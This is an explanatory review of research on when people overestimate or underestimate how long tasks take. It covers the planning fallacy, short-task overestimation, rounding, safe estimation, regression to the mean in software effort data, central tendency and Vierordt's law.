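# When people overestimate how long tasks take: the limits of the planning fallacy

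## What is the planning fallacy, and what counts as an exception?

The planning fallacy is people's tendency to predict that they will finish a task sooner than they do, even though they know that similar tasks ran late. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) named this tendency in *Intuitive Prediction*, which is better known in its published version of 1979. They pointed to scientists and writers who keep underestimating how long projects will take despite years of missing their own schedules, and to engineers who underestimated how long power station repairs would take. They granted that wishful thinking could explain some of these errors, but people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it.

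The planning fallacy is underestimating how long a task will take despite knowing that similar tasks have run late. A novice who misjudges how long a first book will take has made a mistake, but strictly speaking not this one, because the novice has no late books to learn from. People who commit the fallacy believe their next forecast even though they know that earlier ones were wrong. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reports a classroom survey in which students said they had finished about two thirds of their past projects later than they expected.

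The standard demonstration comes from the same paper. The researchers telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were in the last semester of an honours thesis course, and asked each to predict as accurately as possible when they would hand in their thesis. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis arrived. On average the students expected to need 33.9 days and took 55.5. Only 29.7% finished by the date they had predicted. The averages exclude four students who had still not handed in a thesis two semesters later, so the true gap was wider.

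The interviewers also asked the students when they would finish if everything went as well as it possibly could, and when they would finish if everything went as badly as it could. The worst-case dates were 48.6 days ahead on average, about a week less than the students actually needed, and fewer than half of the students finished by them. Although the students underestimated how long they would take, their predicted and actual times correlated at 0.77, which means that those who expected to take longer than their classmates generally did.

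People don't always underestimate how long tasks take. In *Time Predictions*, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) drew on a systematic review and found no general tendency to underestimate or overestimate across all the tasks and projects reported. Software projects of at least 100 working hours did overrun, by a median of about 20%, but people judged many small tasks without bias or allowed too much time for them. Differences in what people were predicting explain part of the conflict between these findings.

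### Working time and finishing date

*Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) distinguishes performance time from completion time. Performance time is the time spent working on a task, excluding pauses and other work. Completion time is the date or hour a person finishes the task, which also depends on delays, interruptions and late starts.

Suppose a woman has an expenses claim to fill in. On Monday she estimates that it will take two hours and promises it to her office for Tuesday. The form does take her two hours, give or take ten minutes. But on Tuesday she covers for a sick colleague, on Wednesday she can't find a receipt, and she doesn't send the claim until Friday. Her estimate of the performance time was almost exactly right, but her predicted completion time was three days too early.

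This is possible because the two predictions rest on different knowledge. To judge the working time, she needs to know about the form. To judge the finishing date, she also needs to know about her colleagues, her other duties, the state of her desk and her habit of putting things off. These extra factors can only add time, so leaving one out can only make her predicted date too early. This is why completion times are more prone to underestimation, as Wiese and colleagues conclude from earlier research.

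A finishing date can depend only loosely on the amount of work, so knowing how long a task takes may not help much in predicting when it will be done. In a second study, Buehler and colleagues asked students about a school project they meant to complete within the week. Among those with an external deadline, the project was due in 12.9 days on average; they predicted finishing in 5.9 days and reported finishing in 11.0. Their actual finishing times correlated strongly with the deadlines (0.82), but their predictions correlated only weakly with them (0.23).

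The distinction between performance time and completion time matters for almost every apparent exception. In a laboratory, participants start at once, work straight through and stop, so the two times are nearly the same, and the experimenter has removed most of what makes people late. If participants overestimate a ten-minute task, their result does not contradict the thesis study, in which students predicted the date they would finish.

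### Measuring the error

A study of ten-minute tasks and a study of two-month theses need a common scale. Researchers on time estimation have used the log proportional error, which is the logarithm of the estimated duration divided by the actual duration:

log proportional error = log₁₀(estimated duration ÷ actual duration)

Zero means a perfect estimate, a positive value an overestimate and a negative value an underestimate. If a person predicts that a task will take 20 minutes and finishes it in 11, the ratio is 1.82 and its logarithm is about +0.26. The measure also works for memories, so they can be compared with predictions. If a person spends 13.5 minutes on a task and remembers it as 10, the ratio is 0.74 and its logarithm is about −0.13. For the thesis students, dividing the average prediction by the average outcome gives a logarithm of about −0.21, although a ratio of two averages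 is not quite the same as the average of each student's own ratio. Natural logarithms would make all these values about 2.3 times as large, so comparing studies requires knowing which base each one used.

Logarithms give equal weight to overestimates and underestimates by the same factor, while percentages give more weight to overestimates. If one person guesses double the true duration and another guesses half of it, their percentage errors are +100% and −50%, which average to a 25% overestimate. On the log scale, their errors are +0.30 and −0.30, which average to zero.

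The deeper difficulty is skew, because estimates can't fall below zero but have no upper limit, so a few very long guesses can pull up the average. If five people estimate a ten-minute task at 6, 7, 8, 9 and 40 minutes, the mean is 14, an overestimate of 40%. The median is 8, an underestimate of 20%, and four of the five guessed too low. The mean log proportional error is about +0.02, which is close to zero. The same answers can therefore show overestimation, underestimation or almost no average error, depending on the summary. A report that "people overestimated" means little unless readers know which summary it used.

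Actual durations are skewed too, for much the same reason, because work can overrun by far more than it can finish early. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite a study of 4,000 software projects in which the median overrun was around 0% and the mean was 107%. They also describe an information technology project with 443 recorded tasks, of which the staff overestimated 215 and underestimated 196. The project still overran by 15%, taking 3,130 hours instead of the predicted 2,723, because a task that takes five times its estimate adds more hours than a quick one can save. The median or the log error shows how the typical estimate errs, but the mean matters to someone paying for the whole project because they pay for the total.

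Because durations are skewed, it also matters what a person means by an estimate. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen use the example of a drive to work that most often takes about 30 minutes, but has a median of about 37 and a mean of about 40. A driver who says "30 minutes" has correctly named the most likely duration, but will seem optimistic on most mornings because the drive usually takes longer. When Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen asked software developers what their own estimates meant, 37% said the effort needed if no unexpected problems arose, 27% said the most likely effort, only 5% said the median, and 22% did not know. Some apparent underestimates may therefore be accurate answers to a different question from the one the researcher meant to ask.

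### Two explanations

Kahneman and Tversky attributed the planning fallacy to people neglecting how long similar tasks took in the past. Psychologists now call predicting from a plan for the current task the inside view, and predicting from the record of similar tasks the outside view. The inside view tends to produce early dates because a plan describes how the work will go if nothing interferes. A builder finishes on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but if ten independent mishaps each have a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 40%. When Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment, 71% of the average student's remarks concerned plans for the work, 3% possible problems and 7% past experience. That is good evidence that people dwell on the plan, but weaker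 evidence that dwelling on it causes the error, since the students who finished on time were not significantly more likely to have mentioned the past. Buehler and colleagues suggest that even a person who recalls an earlier delay can explain it away by blaming something that won't happen this time, such as a visit from the in-laws.

The rival explanation, the memory-bias account, is that people do consult past durations when they predict but misremember them, usually as too short. Hardly anyone times everyday work, and a job spread over several sittings has no clear beginning or end, so people are left with only an impression of its length. If that impression is too short, even a conscientious forecaster who asks "how long did this take me last time?" will predict too little time. The experiments that support this account compare remembered with predicted durations on short tasks, so they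 are more direct evidence about performance time than about finishing dates.

The two accounts can both be true of the same person, but they imply different remedies. A reminder of past tasks should help people who neglect them, but people who misremember how long those tasks took would only recall the wrong duration, so they need a written record. The accounts also have different implications for unfamiliar work. Kahneman and Tversky held that anything that makes a problem seem unique strengthens the neglect of past cases, which suggests that people should underestimate novel tasks most. On the memory-bias account, people have no past durations to misremember when a task is novel, so the underestimate should shrink or vanish.

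### What would count as a reversal

A reversal is a systematic overestimate, meaning that a group of people, or one person over many tasks, overestimates durations more reliably than chance would produce, so the typical log proportional error is above zero. Two weaker results can look much like a reversal but don't meet this definition.

A forecast can underestimate by less without becoming an overestimate. When told to imagine the worst, thesis students still predicted finishing dates that were too early by 6.9 days on average, compared with 21.6 days for their best guesses. The 6.9-day gap was too small to distinguish from chance, but it doesn't show that the students had become pessimists.

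The other is greater scatter. Bias is the average error with its sign kept, while accuracy depends on the size of the errors regardless of sign, so one can change without the other. If one forecast is 10% too high and another 10% too low, the bias is zero but the average size of the error is still 10%. In the thesis study, the average size of the error was 22.6 days for the best guesses and 23.2 days for the worst-case dates, so asking for pessimism removed most of the bias without making the forecasts more accurate. Overestimates contributed only about half a day per student to the error in the best guesses, but about eight days to the error in the worst-case dates. These overestimates offset part of the other students' underestimates and moved the group's bias towards zero. A study in which people's guesses on an unfamiliar task are widely scattered in both directions may likewise show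 no bias, or a few enormous guesses may inflate its mean, even if the typical person didn't overestimate.

Whether an overestimate counts as an exception also depends on whose task it is and which duration is being estimated. The planning fallacy is an error about one's own work, so when Buehler and colleagues found that observers overestimated how long other people would take, they had found a limit to the fallacy, not a reversal of it. People can also overestimate performance time, the time spent working on a task, and still underestimate completion time, the time until it is finished. A man who allows three hours for a two-hour job will still miss the date he promised if he starts a day late.

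## Are short tasks overestimated?

Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie (2005), in *Underestimating the Duration of Future Events*, reviewed 14 studies in which researchers had recorded both how long people expected a task to take and how long it took. The studies gave 35 comparisons, and in 25 of them people predicted too little time. Forsyth and Burt (2006), in *The effect that rounding to prototypical values has on expected duration estimation*, sorted the same comparisons by the length of the task. People underestimated 10 of the 18 tasks that took less than an hour, 3 of the 4 that took between 2.4 and 16.8 hours, and 11 of the 13 that took a day or more. (These add up to 24, one fewer than the total that Forsyth and Burt give.)

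The share of underestimates rises with task length, from 56% to 75% to 85%, but this is weak evidence. If length made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between the shortest and longest groups would still occur about 13% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. That calculation also assumes the comparisons are independent, and they aren't, because ten of the 18 short tasks come from one study, Burt and Kemp's *Construction of Activity Duration and Time Management Potential* (1994). Its participants overestimated seven of the ten. The nearly even split among short tasks is due to this study, since it accounts for at most three of the ten short underestimates, and people underestimated at least seven of the eight short tasks in the other five papers.

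Some of those eight comparisons are also doubtful as evidence about short tasks. In one, 89 drivers queuing for petrol expected to wait about 19 minutes and waited 28.8, but waiting in a queue is not work. In another, people took 70.5 minutes to build a computer stand, which is over the hour. The long tasks also differ from the short ones in more than length. Students in the thesis study, which had the longest task at 55.5 days, predicted completion time rather than performance time, and that difference may account for some of the rise in underestimation.

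### Tasks timed to the minute

Experiments on short tasks give a cleaner test because every participant predicts performance time. Burt and Kemp asked students to estimate how long ten activities would take, such as walking a specified route, filling in a form and sorting a pack of cards, and then timed them. The median estimates ranged from 2 to 15 minutes. For a proofreading task, the median estimate was 15 minutes and the median actual time was 11.

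Francis-Smythe and Robertson, in *On the Relationship Between Time Management and Time Estimation* (1999), point out that a few of Burt and Kemp's participants guessed far too high, and suspect that these guesses hid a planning fallacy among the other participants. A few enormous guesses could distort a mean, but they can't move a median far, and the median estimate was too long for seven of the ten tasks.

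Their own experiment is a better example of the problem. They asked 48 students and staff at a college to estimate, in seconds, how long they would take to check three pages of text for spelling mistakes. The mean estimate was 429 seconds and the mean time 357, an overestimate of 20%. The median estimate was 300 seconds and the median time 349, an underestimate of 14%. Nearly half of the participants guessed at least a quarter too low, while one guessed about three and a half times the true duration. The typical participant underestimated, and the 2005 review, which used medians, counted the task as an underestimate. If it had used means, it would have counted the task as an overestimate.

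*Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration* (Roy and Christenfeld, 2008) tested length directly, with tasks that took between 1 and 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate tasks of less than two minutes and to underestimate long ones, both when they predicted the duration and when they remembered it. The result extends Vierordt's law, an old finding that people overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones, to predictions. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that participants received stacks of paper of different heights and predicted how long they would need to count the sheets. Since the work was the same at every length, differences in the kind of task can't explain why the error changed.

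Forsyth and Burt ran two experiments that were more like a working day. In each, 40 students imagined they were in an office, read descriptions of six tasks, and wrote a schedule showing how long they expected the tasks to take. They then did the tasks while a researcher behind a partition timed them. Each student estimated three tasks individually and the other three as a set, so each single-task figure comes from 20 people. The tasks took about 3 to 7 minutes in one experiment and about 19 to 36 in the other. The table lists the single-task results from both experiments in order of task length.

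| Task | Mean actual time (minutes) | Mean estimate | Median estimate | Participants who overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put 20 job applications in order | 3.1 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 95% |
| Get river reports by telephone | 3.9 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 90% |
| Deliver eight letters | 4.2 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 100% |
| Buy a candy bar | 4.7 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 75% |
| Proofread 3 pages | 7.0 | 8.3 | 6.5 | 60% |
| Enter 5 bills and update the balance | 7.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 45% |
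| Put 100 job applications in order | 18.7 | 25.8 | 20.0 | 80% |
| Enter 20 bills and update the balance | 22.2 | 22.6 | 20.0 | 50% |
| Write a two-page report | 22.3 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 60% |
| Proofread 13 pages | 24.5 | 23.7 | 20.0 | 50% |
| Look up contact details | 30.6 | 25.3 | 30.0 | 40% |
| Find journal subscription rates | 35.7 | 36.2 | 35.0 | 60% |

For the four tasks that took less than five minutes, between 75% and 100% of the students overestimated. All 20 who estimated the letter delivery allowed too much time. For tasks of seven minutes or more, the estimates showed no consistent bias. With 20 people, a 60% majority means little, because a fair coin gives at least 12 heads in 20 tosses about a quarter of the time. Among these longer tasks, only the larger pile of job applications clearly departed from an even split, with most students overestimating.

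Three of the tasks appear at two lengths, though different students did the long versions. The mean overestimate was smaller for the long version of all three tasks, and became a slight underestimate only in proofreading. There, the mean estimate fell from 119% of the actual time for a 3-page document to 97% for a 13-page one. It fell from 114% to 102% for the bills and from 210% to 138% for the job applications.

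### Rounding to five minutes

Forsyth and Burt attribute much of this overestimation to rounding. In their account, people place the new task in a familiar category and recall roughly how long such tasks take, rather than how long one past task took. They then report the nearest convenient number, which for short tasks is often a multiple of five minutes.

Suppose a clerk knows from experience that sorting a small pile of letters takes her about three minutes. If she answers in multiples of five, she can't say zero, so she says five. Her estimate is 67% too high, a log proportional error of +0.22, even though she knows how long the work takes. She would also round a seven-minute job to five, which is 29% too low (−0.15), and an eight-minute job to ten, which is 25% too high (+0.10).

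So rounding to the nearest five pushes up the estimate of every task shorter than five minutes. For longer tasks the direction alternates: down between 5 and 7.5 minutes, up between 7.5 and 10. The error also becomes smaller relative to the task, because it never exceeds two and a half minutes, which is about 8% of a half-hour job. Rounding therefore predicts a strong bias on very short tasks and almost none, on average, on longer ones. It doesn't predict that people will underestimate long tasks.

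The students in the experiment with the shorter tasks rounded heavily. Of their 160 estimates, 73% were multiples of five minutes and 51% were five or ten. The small pile of job applications matches the clerk's case almost exactly, since it took 3.1 minutes and the most common estimate was five. Francis-Smythe and Robertson asked for answers in seconds and still got a median of 300, which is five minutes. Their participants took nearly six minutes, so if they were rounding, it made their estimates too short. Forsyth and Burt suggest that diaries and planners may strengthen the habit because they divide the day into slots of 15 minutes or more.

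Rounding explains other results less well. The river reports took 3.9 minutes, which is five to the nearest multiple of five, but the median estimate was nine, so these students must have misjudged the telephone call or deliberately allowed extra time. Nor do people always round to multiples of five, since the median estimates for three of Burt and Kemp's tasks were 2, 2.2 and 3 minutes. And about three quarters of the estimates from drivers in the petrol queue were multiples of five, yet the drivers underestimated the wait by a third. Rounding makes estimates coarser, but it guarantees an overestimate only when a task is shorter than the smallest unit a person is willing to use.

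### Allowing extra time to be safe

Burt and Kemp proposed another cause, which they called safe estimation. People who schedule their work have reason to avoid overrunning, which is stressful and makes them look unreliable. Finishing early does them little harm if they can go straight on to something else, so it is sensible to name a longer time than the one they think most likely.

How much padding to add depends on how much worse it is to run late than to have time left over. If each minute of lateness is three times as bad as each minute left over, the best estimate is the time within which the task would be done on three occasions out of four, because 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75. Someone who follows this rule will overestimate most tasks without having misjudged any of them. People can also pad an estimate by rounding it up. Forsyth and Burt argue that someone who thinks a job will take "between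 five and ten minutes" is more likely to choose ten, to be safe.

If people add a roughly fixed allowance to their estimates, the padding should be proportionally largest on short tasks. The figures in the table are compatible with that. On average, the students allowed 2.7 minutes too much for the six shorter tasks and 1.3 minutes too much for the six longer ones. These amounts are of the same order, but the first is 53% of the average short task and the second only 5% of the average long one. However, the errors on the longer tasks ranged from 5.3 minutes too little to 7.1 too much, so they don't prove that everyone added the same allowance.

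A better test would vary what people can do with the time they save. Francis-Smythe and Robertson suggest that their study and Burt and Kemp's, compared with each other, did this unintentionally. Burt and Kemp's students knew they could start the next activity as soon as they finished one. Francis-Smythe and Robertson moved everyone from task to task together, so a participant who finished early gained nothing. The typical participant allowed four minutes too much for proofreading in the earlier study and nearly a minute too little for checking spelling in the later one, a difference in the direction that safe estimation predicts. But the two groups also read different texts, and Francis-Smythe and Robertson acknowledge that differences in the participants, or even in font and line spacing, could explain the result. Nobody randomly assigned people to keep or lose their spare time, so the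 comparison is suggestive at most.

The two studies also disagree about people who think they manage their time well. Burt and Kemp found that such people were rather poor at predicting how long activities would take, while Francis-Smythe and Robertson found that people who felt in control of their time were more accurate. Both results make sense if organised people are the ones who add extra time to their estimates when doing so is useful. But nobody has tested this explanation, and the studies used partly different questionnaires. The later study's correlation between perceived control and the size of the error was also modest (−0.31).

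The main difficulty for safe estimation is that people have more reason to pad their estimates for long jobs than for short ones. Being a day late with a report causes more trouble than being a minute late back from the pigeonholes. Forsyth and Burt answer that interruptions, such as phone calls and visits from colleagues, accumulate over a long job, and that people find it hard to allow for them. That may well be true of office work, but it can't explain why participants counting paper in a laboratory, with nobody to interrupt them, underestimated tasks of only a few minutes.

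### Where the crossover lies

If people overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones, there should be a length at which they are right on average. Roy and Christenfeld's results put it near two minutes. Another experiment from the same research group gives a figure more than twice as long. Roy, Christenfeld and Jones (2012), in *Actors, observers, and the estimation of task duration*, had students either count out 250 sheets of paper or look for spelling errors in a one-page story. Those who were about to count predicted a median of 5 minutes and took 7, and 83% of them underestimated. Those who were about to check spelling predicted 5.5 minutes and took 4, and 78% overestimated. Roy and colleagues fitted a line to all the predictions, including those of students who only watched:

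log proportional error = 0.43 − 0.08 × actual duration in minutes

The error is zero when the duration is 0.43 ÷ 0.08, or about 5.4 minutes. Because the published coefficients have only two decimal places, the exact duration could be anywhere between 5 and 6 minutes.

The point where the line crosses zero is not a constant of human judgement. The line runs between one task that students overestimated and another that they underestimated, so the crossing point depended a lot on the choice of tasks. Roy and colleagues caution that counting paper is simpler than checking spelling, and that this, rather than length, may have caused the difference. But slow spell-checkers and fast paper-counters, who took about equally long, made similar errors, which supports length as the explanation.

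In other studies, the crossover came at even longer durations. Burt and Kemp's students overestimated the time for a proofreading task that took 11 minutes, and Forsyth and Burt's overestimated the time for sorting 100 job applications, which took nearly 19 minutes. The results hardest to reconcile with any fixed crossover come from two tasks that each took about seven minutes. In one experiment, 83% of people underestimated the time it took to count paper, while in another, 60% overestimated the time it took to proofread three pages.

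Several differences between the studies could produce this disagreement. Roy and colleagues asked for an answer in minutes and seconds, which discourages rounding, while Forsyth and Burt let people answer as they liked. Forsyth and Burt's students were also drawing up a schedule, which gave them more reason to pad their estimates than students who simply predict how long a stack of paper will take. The result can depend on whether a study uses the mean or the median. For the seven-minute job of entering five bills, the mean estimate was eight minutes and the median was five, so the mean shows overestimation and the median shows underestimation. People's estimates may also drift towards the middle of the range of durations they have in mind (central tendency). If so, "short" means short for that setting, and the crossover moves with the range.

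People commonly seem to overestimate how long tasks of under five minutes will take, especially when they are making a schedule. For tasks of 5 to 40 minutes, length alone doesn't predict whether people will overestimate or underestimate, because that also depends on the task and on how the researcher asks for the estimate.

### Small jobs at work

Almost all the participants in these experiments were students doing tasks that psychologists had designed. Professionals who estimate parts of a project have more practice and more at stake, and even their small jobs usually last hours or days. If they also switched from overestimating to underestimating at two or five minutes, they would underestimate nearly every job.

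In *Experts' Estimates of Task Durations in Software Development Projects*, Thomas, Hill and Allen (2000) compared experts' estimates for the tasks in a software project with the time the tasks took. The experts overestimated most of the tasks, but the mean error was an underestimate of about 1%. The 443-task project that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe showed a similar but weaker pattern.

Experts would get the same result with no bias related to task length, so it need not be the laboratory pattern on a larger scale, with professionals padding the many small jobs and underestimating the few big ones. Imagine ten jobs that look identical beforehand. Nine of them take four hours, and one runs into trouble and takes 14. The ten jobs need 50 hours in total, so an expert who wants the budget to come out right should allow five hours for each. She will overestimate nine jobs by one hour each,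 underestimate the other by nine hours, and get the total right. Someone who estimates the mean of a distribution skewed in this way well should overestimate most jobs and still have a mean error near zero.

Thomas and colleagues' overall result can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't separate small tasks from large ones. To test whether professionals overestimate small tasks in particular, an analyst would need the estimated and actual times for many tasks, sorted by size. *The CESAW dataset* (2021) describes task-by-task records from 36 software projects between 2010 and 2017 at three companies working in avionics, business intelligence and design automation. Even with records like these, the analyst would need a measure of size that was fixed before the work began. If size is measured by the time taken, a task that ran into trouble looks both large and underestimated.

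## Is the effect of task length partly a statistical artefact?

Jobs that run into trouble take longer than expected, so when jobs are sorted by how long they took, the troubled ones tend to be among the longest. Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Kitchenham (2012), in *How Does Project Size Affect Cost Estimation Error?*, argue that this helps make it look as if people underestimate large projects more than small ones. They were writing about cost, but the argument applies equally to hours, and it casts doubt on much of the evidence that errors depend on task length.

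Suppose a decorator looks at three rooms and estimates 10 hours for each. The first takes 5 hours, the second 10, and the third 20 because the plaster turns out to be damp. She overestimated the short job by 100% and underestimated the long one by 50%, which gives log proportional errors of +0.30 and −0.30. A graph of these errors against the hours worked would slope steeply downwards. Yet she gave all three rooms the same estimate and couldn't have told them apart, so length can't have affected her judgement. The slope appears because the damp plaster both puts the third room among the long jobs and makes its estimate too low.

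This is called regression to the mean. Francis Galton noticed in the nineteenth century that the children of very tall parents are, on average, shorter than their parents. The parents of very tall children are also, on average, shorter than their children, so the pattern can't be caused by a biological force pulling each generation towards the middle. It appears whenever two quantities correlate imperfectly, as estimated and actual durations always do.

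The effect can be large even when the correlation is high. Suppose estimates have no overall bias, are as widely spread as actual times, and correlate with them at 0.8 when both are put on a log scale. Jobs that take ten times as long as the typical job will then have estimates only 10^0.8, or about 6.3, times the typical estimate, which is 37% too low. But jobs with estimates ten times the typical one will take only 6.3 times as long as the typical job, so those estimates are 58% too high. The same people doing the same jobs can therefore appear to underestimate long work or overestimate it, depending on whether the analyst sorts jobs by actual or estimated time.

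### Sorting by the estimate instead

Sorting the decorator's jobs by estimate puts all three in one group with an average log error of zero, so the apparent effect of length disappears. But this method can also create a false pattern. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen imagine several people predicting how long they will need to watch a television series that lasts 100 hours. Those who predict more than 100 hours overestimate and those who predict less underestimate, so sorting by prediction makes the "long" jobs look overestimated and the "short" ones underestimated, even though everyone has the same job.

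Published findings differ depending on how the studies measured task size. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a comparison of 13 studies. In all seven that measured size by actual time or cost, people underestimated larger tasks more. Jørgensen and colleagues report that in the studies that measured size by the estimate, the percentage overrun either fell as size increased or didn't change.

A large set of records shows how little either method can settle. Jones and Cullum (2019), in *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset*, analysed about 10,000 task estimates that 22 developers made over ten years at one software company. They fitted this equation:

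actual hours = 1.1 × (estimated hours)^0.87

If the exponent were 1, the percentage error would be the same at every length. With an exponent of 0.87, tasks with ten times the estimate take only about 7.4 times as long. Tasks that developers estimated at one hour took 1.36 hours on average, and those estimated at 100 hours took 63. The fitted line shows underestimates below about two hours and overestimates above that, the reverse of the laboratory pattern.

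Jones and Cullum suggest that people may not study a small task for long enough to notice its pitfalls, and that interruptions can take up a large share of a short task. Both ideas are plausible, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern without them. The equation explains just over 70% of the variance, which is enough to work out roughly what would happen if the tasks were sorted by how long they took. The exponent for predicting time from estimate, multiplied by the exponent for predicting estimate from time, equals the share of variance explained, so the second exponent must be about 0.70 ÷ 0.87, or 0.80. Tasks that took ten times as long therefore had estimates only about 6.4 times as high. When the tasks are sorted this way, the developers seem to have underestimated the long ones.

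If chance affects the estimates and the actual times independently, the true exponent lies between 0.87 and 1 ÷ 0.80 (about 1.24). An exponent of 1 means that task length has no effect, and a higher one means that long tasks overrun more. Because the range includes values on both sides of 1, ten years of records don't establish even the direction of the effect.

Developers usually entered their hours at the end of the day and had to account for seven hours, so the recorded times partly reflect memory and rounding. Some of the largest estimates were also rough figures for work that a client approved without further analysis. Rough estimates regress more toward the mean than careful ones, which may help to explain why tasks estimated at 100 hours took so much less time.

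*The CESAW dataset* depends less on recollection, because the software developers it covers timed their work with an electronic stopwatch. But many of their estimates came partly from a formula, because the planning method divided the effort for each piece of software among phases, such as design and coding, in proportions taken from past work. Regression to the mean affects estimates made by formulas as much as those made by people, so an apparent length effect in these records needn't reflect human judgement.

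Whatever its cause, the pattern is still useful to a manager who has only the estimate to go on. If tasks that a company estimated at 100 hours have taken 63 hours on average, then 63 hours is a better forecast for the next task with that estimate. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the developers overestimated those tasks because the tasks were long.

The same problem affects judgements of time already spent. Hart, Warren and Edwards (2025), in *Time-on-task estimation for tasks lasting hours spread over multiple days*, contrast two findings. In a study by Balcı and colleagues, about 24,500 people judged how long they had spent on a set of questionnaires, and tended to overestimate times under 15 minutes and underestimate longer ones. In a study of working weeks, people who claimed fewer than 25 hours had underestimated their hours, according to their diaries, and people who claimed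 more than 25 had overestimated them. Hart and colleagues say the differences in method and setting rule out a direct comparison. One difference is that the first result sorts people by actual time and the second by their own estimate, and regression to the mean predicts opposite patterns in the two cases.

### Fixing the length in advance

An experimenter can avoid both problems by setting the amount of work before anyone estimates it or does it. For example, she could give some decorators a small room and others a room three times the size. Floor area doesn't depend on luck or guesswork, and both groups will include fast and slow workers, optimists and pessimists, so their individual deviations largely cancel out. If estimates for the large room still fall further short of the actual time, the size of the job must be part of the reason.

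Researchers set the length of the task in the experiment where people predicted how long they would need to count stacks of paper, and people were more optimistic about the taller stacks. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report the same result from other experiments in which the researchers set the length. Forsyth and Burt also set the length of three office tasks, by choosing the number of pages, bills or job applications. Each task came in two sizes, and the mean overestimate was smaller for the longer versions.

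Comparisons between different kinds of task are less reliable, even in a laboratory. If a task is harder than it looks, like painting the room with damp plaster, people will give low estimates and the task will take a long time. Averaging over many participants removes the effect of individual luck but not of the task's hidden difficulty.

The objection also weakens the estimate that overestimates turn into underestimates at 5.4 minutes. Roy, Christenfeld and Jones fitted their line to the time each participant took, so working slowly counted as having a longer task. On any task, people who are slower than they expected will look more like underestimators, and people who are faster will look more like overestimators. This would bring the errors of slow spell-checkers and fast paper-counters closer together even if length had no influence on predictions, so their similarity is weaker evidence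 for length as the cause than it seemed.

### Why estimates move towards the middle

Since an effect of length remains when experimenters set the length themselves, something in people's judgement must contribute to it. One candidate is central tendency, the pull of estimates towards the middle of the range that a person has met or expects. A simple formula describes it:

estimate = w × evidence + (1 − w) × expected average

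The evidence is the duration suggested by the details of this task, and w is its weight, between 0 and 1. Take a mechanic whose repairs average 30 minutes and who gives the evidence a weight of 0.7. If a repair looks like a 10-minute job, she estimates 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16 minutes. If it looks like a 60-minute job, she estimates 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 30 = 51 minutes. When the evidence is right, her estimate is 60% too high for the short repair and 15% too low for the long one.

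This way of estimating is sensible only when first impressions are unreliable. Suppose the mechanic's repairs take 20, 30 or 40 minutes, equally often, and for repairs of each length her first impression is 10 minutes too low half the time and 10 minutes too high the other half. If she reports her impressions unchanged, her estimates will be unbiased for every length of repair, but each will be wrong by 10 minutes. The table shows what happens if she instead gives her impression a weight of 0.4 and the average of 30 minutes a weight of 0.6.

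| True length (minutes) | First impression | Estimate with w = 0.4 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 or 30 | 22 or 30 | +6 |
| 30 | 20 or 40 | 26 or 34 | 0 |
| 40 | 30 or 50 | 30 or 38 | −6 |

The average size of her error falls from 10 minutes to 5.3, although she now overestimates the short repairs by 6 minutes on average and underestimates the long ones by the same amount. The adjustment still helps because extreme impressions are usually exaggerated. An impression of 50 minutes, for example, can only come from a 40-minute repair that seemed longer than it was.

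The weight that makes the average squared error smallest depends on how much the jobs vary and how unreliable the evidence is:

w = variance of true lengths ÷ (variance of true lengths + variance of errors in the evidence)

For the mechanic, w is 66.7 ÷ (66.7 + 100) = 0.4. With perfect evidence, w would be 1 and she could ignore the average. If the evidence were worse, or her repairs more alike, she would need to rely on the average more. *Conceptually plausible Bayesian inference in interval timing* adds that uncertainty about a duration grows with its length, so the pull toward the average should be stronger for long durations than for short ones. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen conclude that people who want their predictions to be accurate on average may not need to correct this bias.

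The formula also implies that someone who moves her estimates towards the middle by the right amount will show no trend when an analyst sorts them by estimate. The exponent of 0.87 in the software records suggests that the developers moved theirs too little. They could have reduced their errors by lowering their longest estimates and raising their shortest, although this would have made them look more biased to anyone sorting by outcome.

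Timing experiments show that people do shift their judgements in this way. In one that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, participants watched a circle on a screen and then pressed a key to reproduce how long it had been visible. In the first session the durations ran from 494 to 847 milliseconds, and people made the longest one too short. A week later the durations ran from 847 to 1,200 milliseconds, and the same people made the 847-millisecond one, now the shortest, too long. Acerbi, Wolpert and Vijayakumar (2012), in *Internal Representations of Temporal Statistics and Feedback Calibrate Motor-Sensory Interval Timing*, tested two overlapping ranges and found the same bias towards the middle of each range, with little bias for durations already near the middle.

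These tasks last about a second, and the participants had just experienced the duration they were judging. A person predicting a week's work has a vaguer idea of the task and no obvious range to compare it with. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen say there is very little research on which past durations people draw on when they predict, but they report their own experiment with software professionals. One group estimated a large task before a medium-sized one, and another group estimated a small task before the same medium-sized one. The median estimate for the medium task was 195 hours after the large task and 95 hours after the small one. Both groups were estimating the same job, so its true length can't explain the difference.

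### The dispute over Vierordt's law

Central tendency is now a common explanation for Vierordt's law, the finding that people overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones. Karl Vierordt, a physiologist at Tübingen, published it in 1868 after experiments in which he was usually the only participant. An assistant marked an interval with two clicks, and Vierordt clicked a third time when he thought an equal interval had passed. In one series of 1,104 trials, his intervals were 14.7% too long when the original was about 0.2 seconds and 8.1% too short when it was more than 8 seconds. The errors changed from too long to too short at a little over two seconds.

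Glasauer and Shi argue in *The origin of Vierordt's law* (2021) that the order of the trials was responsible. Vierordt's assistant gave him intervals of arbitrary length, so a very short one could follow a very long one. Vierordt had adapted his method from one devised by Gustav Fechner, who repeated each magnitude ten times before moving to the next, in ascending or descending order. In 1930 Herbert Woodrow tested one interval per day, repeating it 50 times, and found no consistent overestimates or underestimates.

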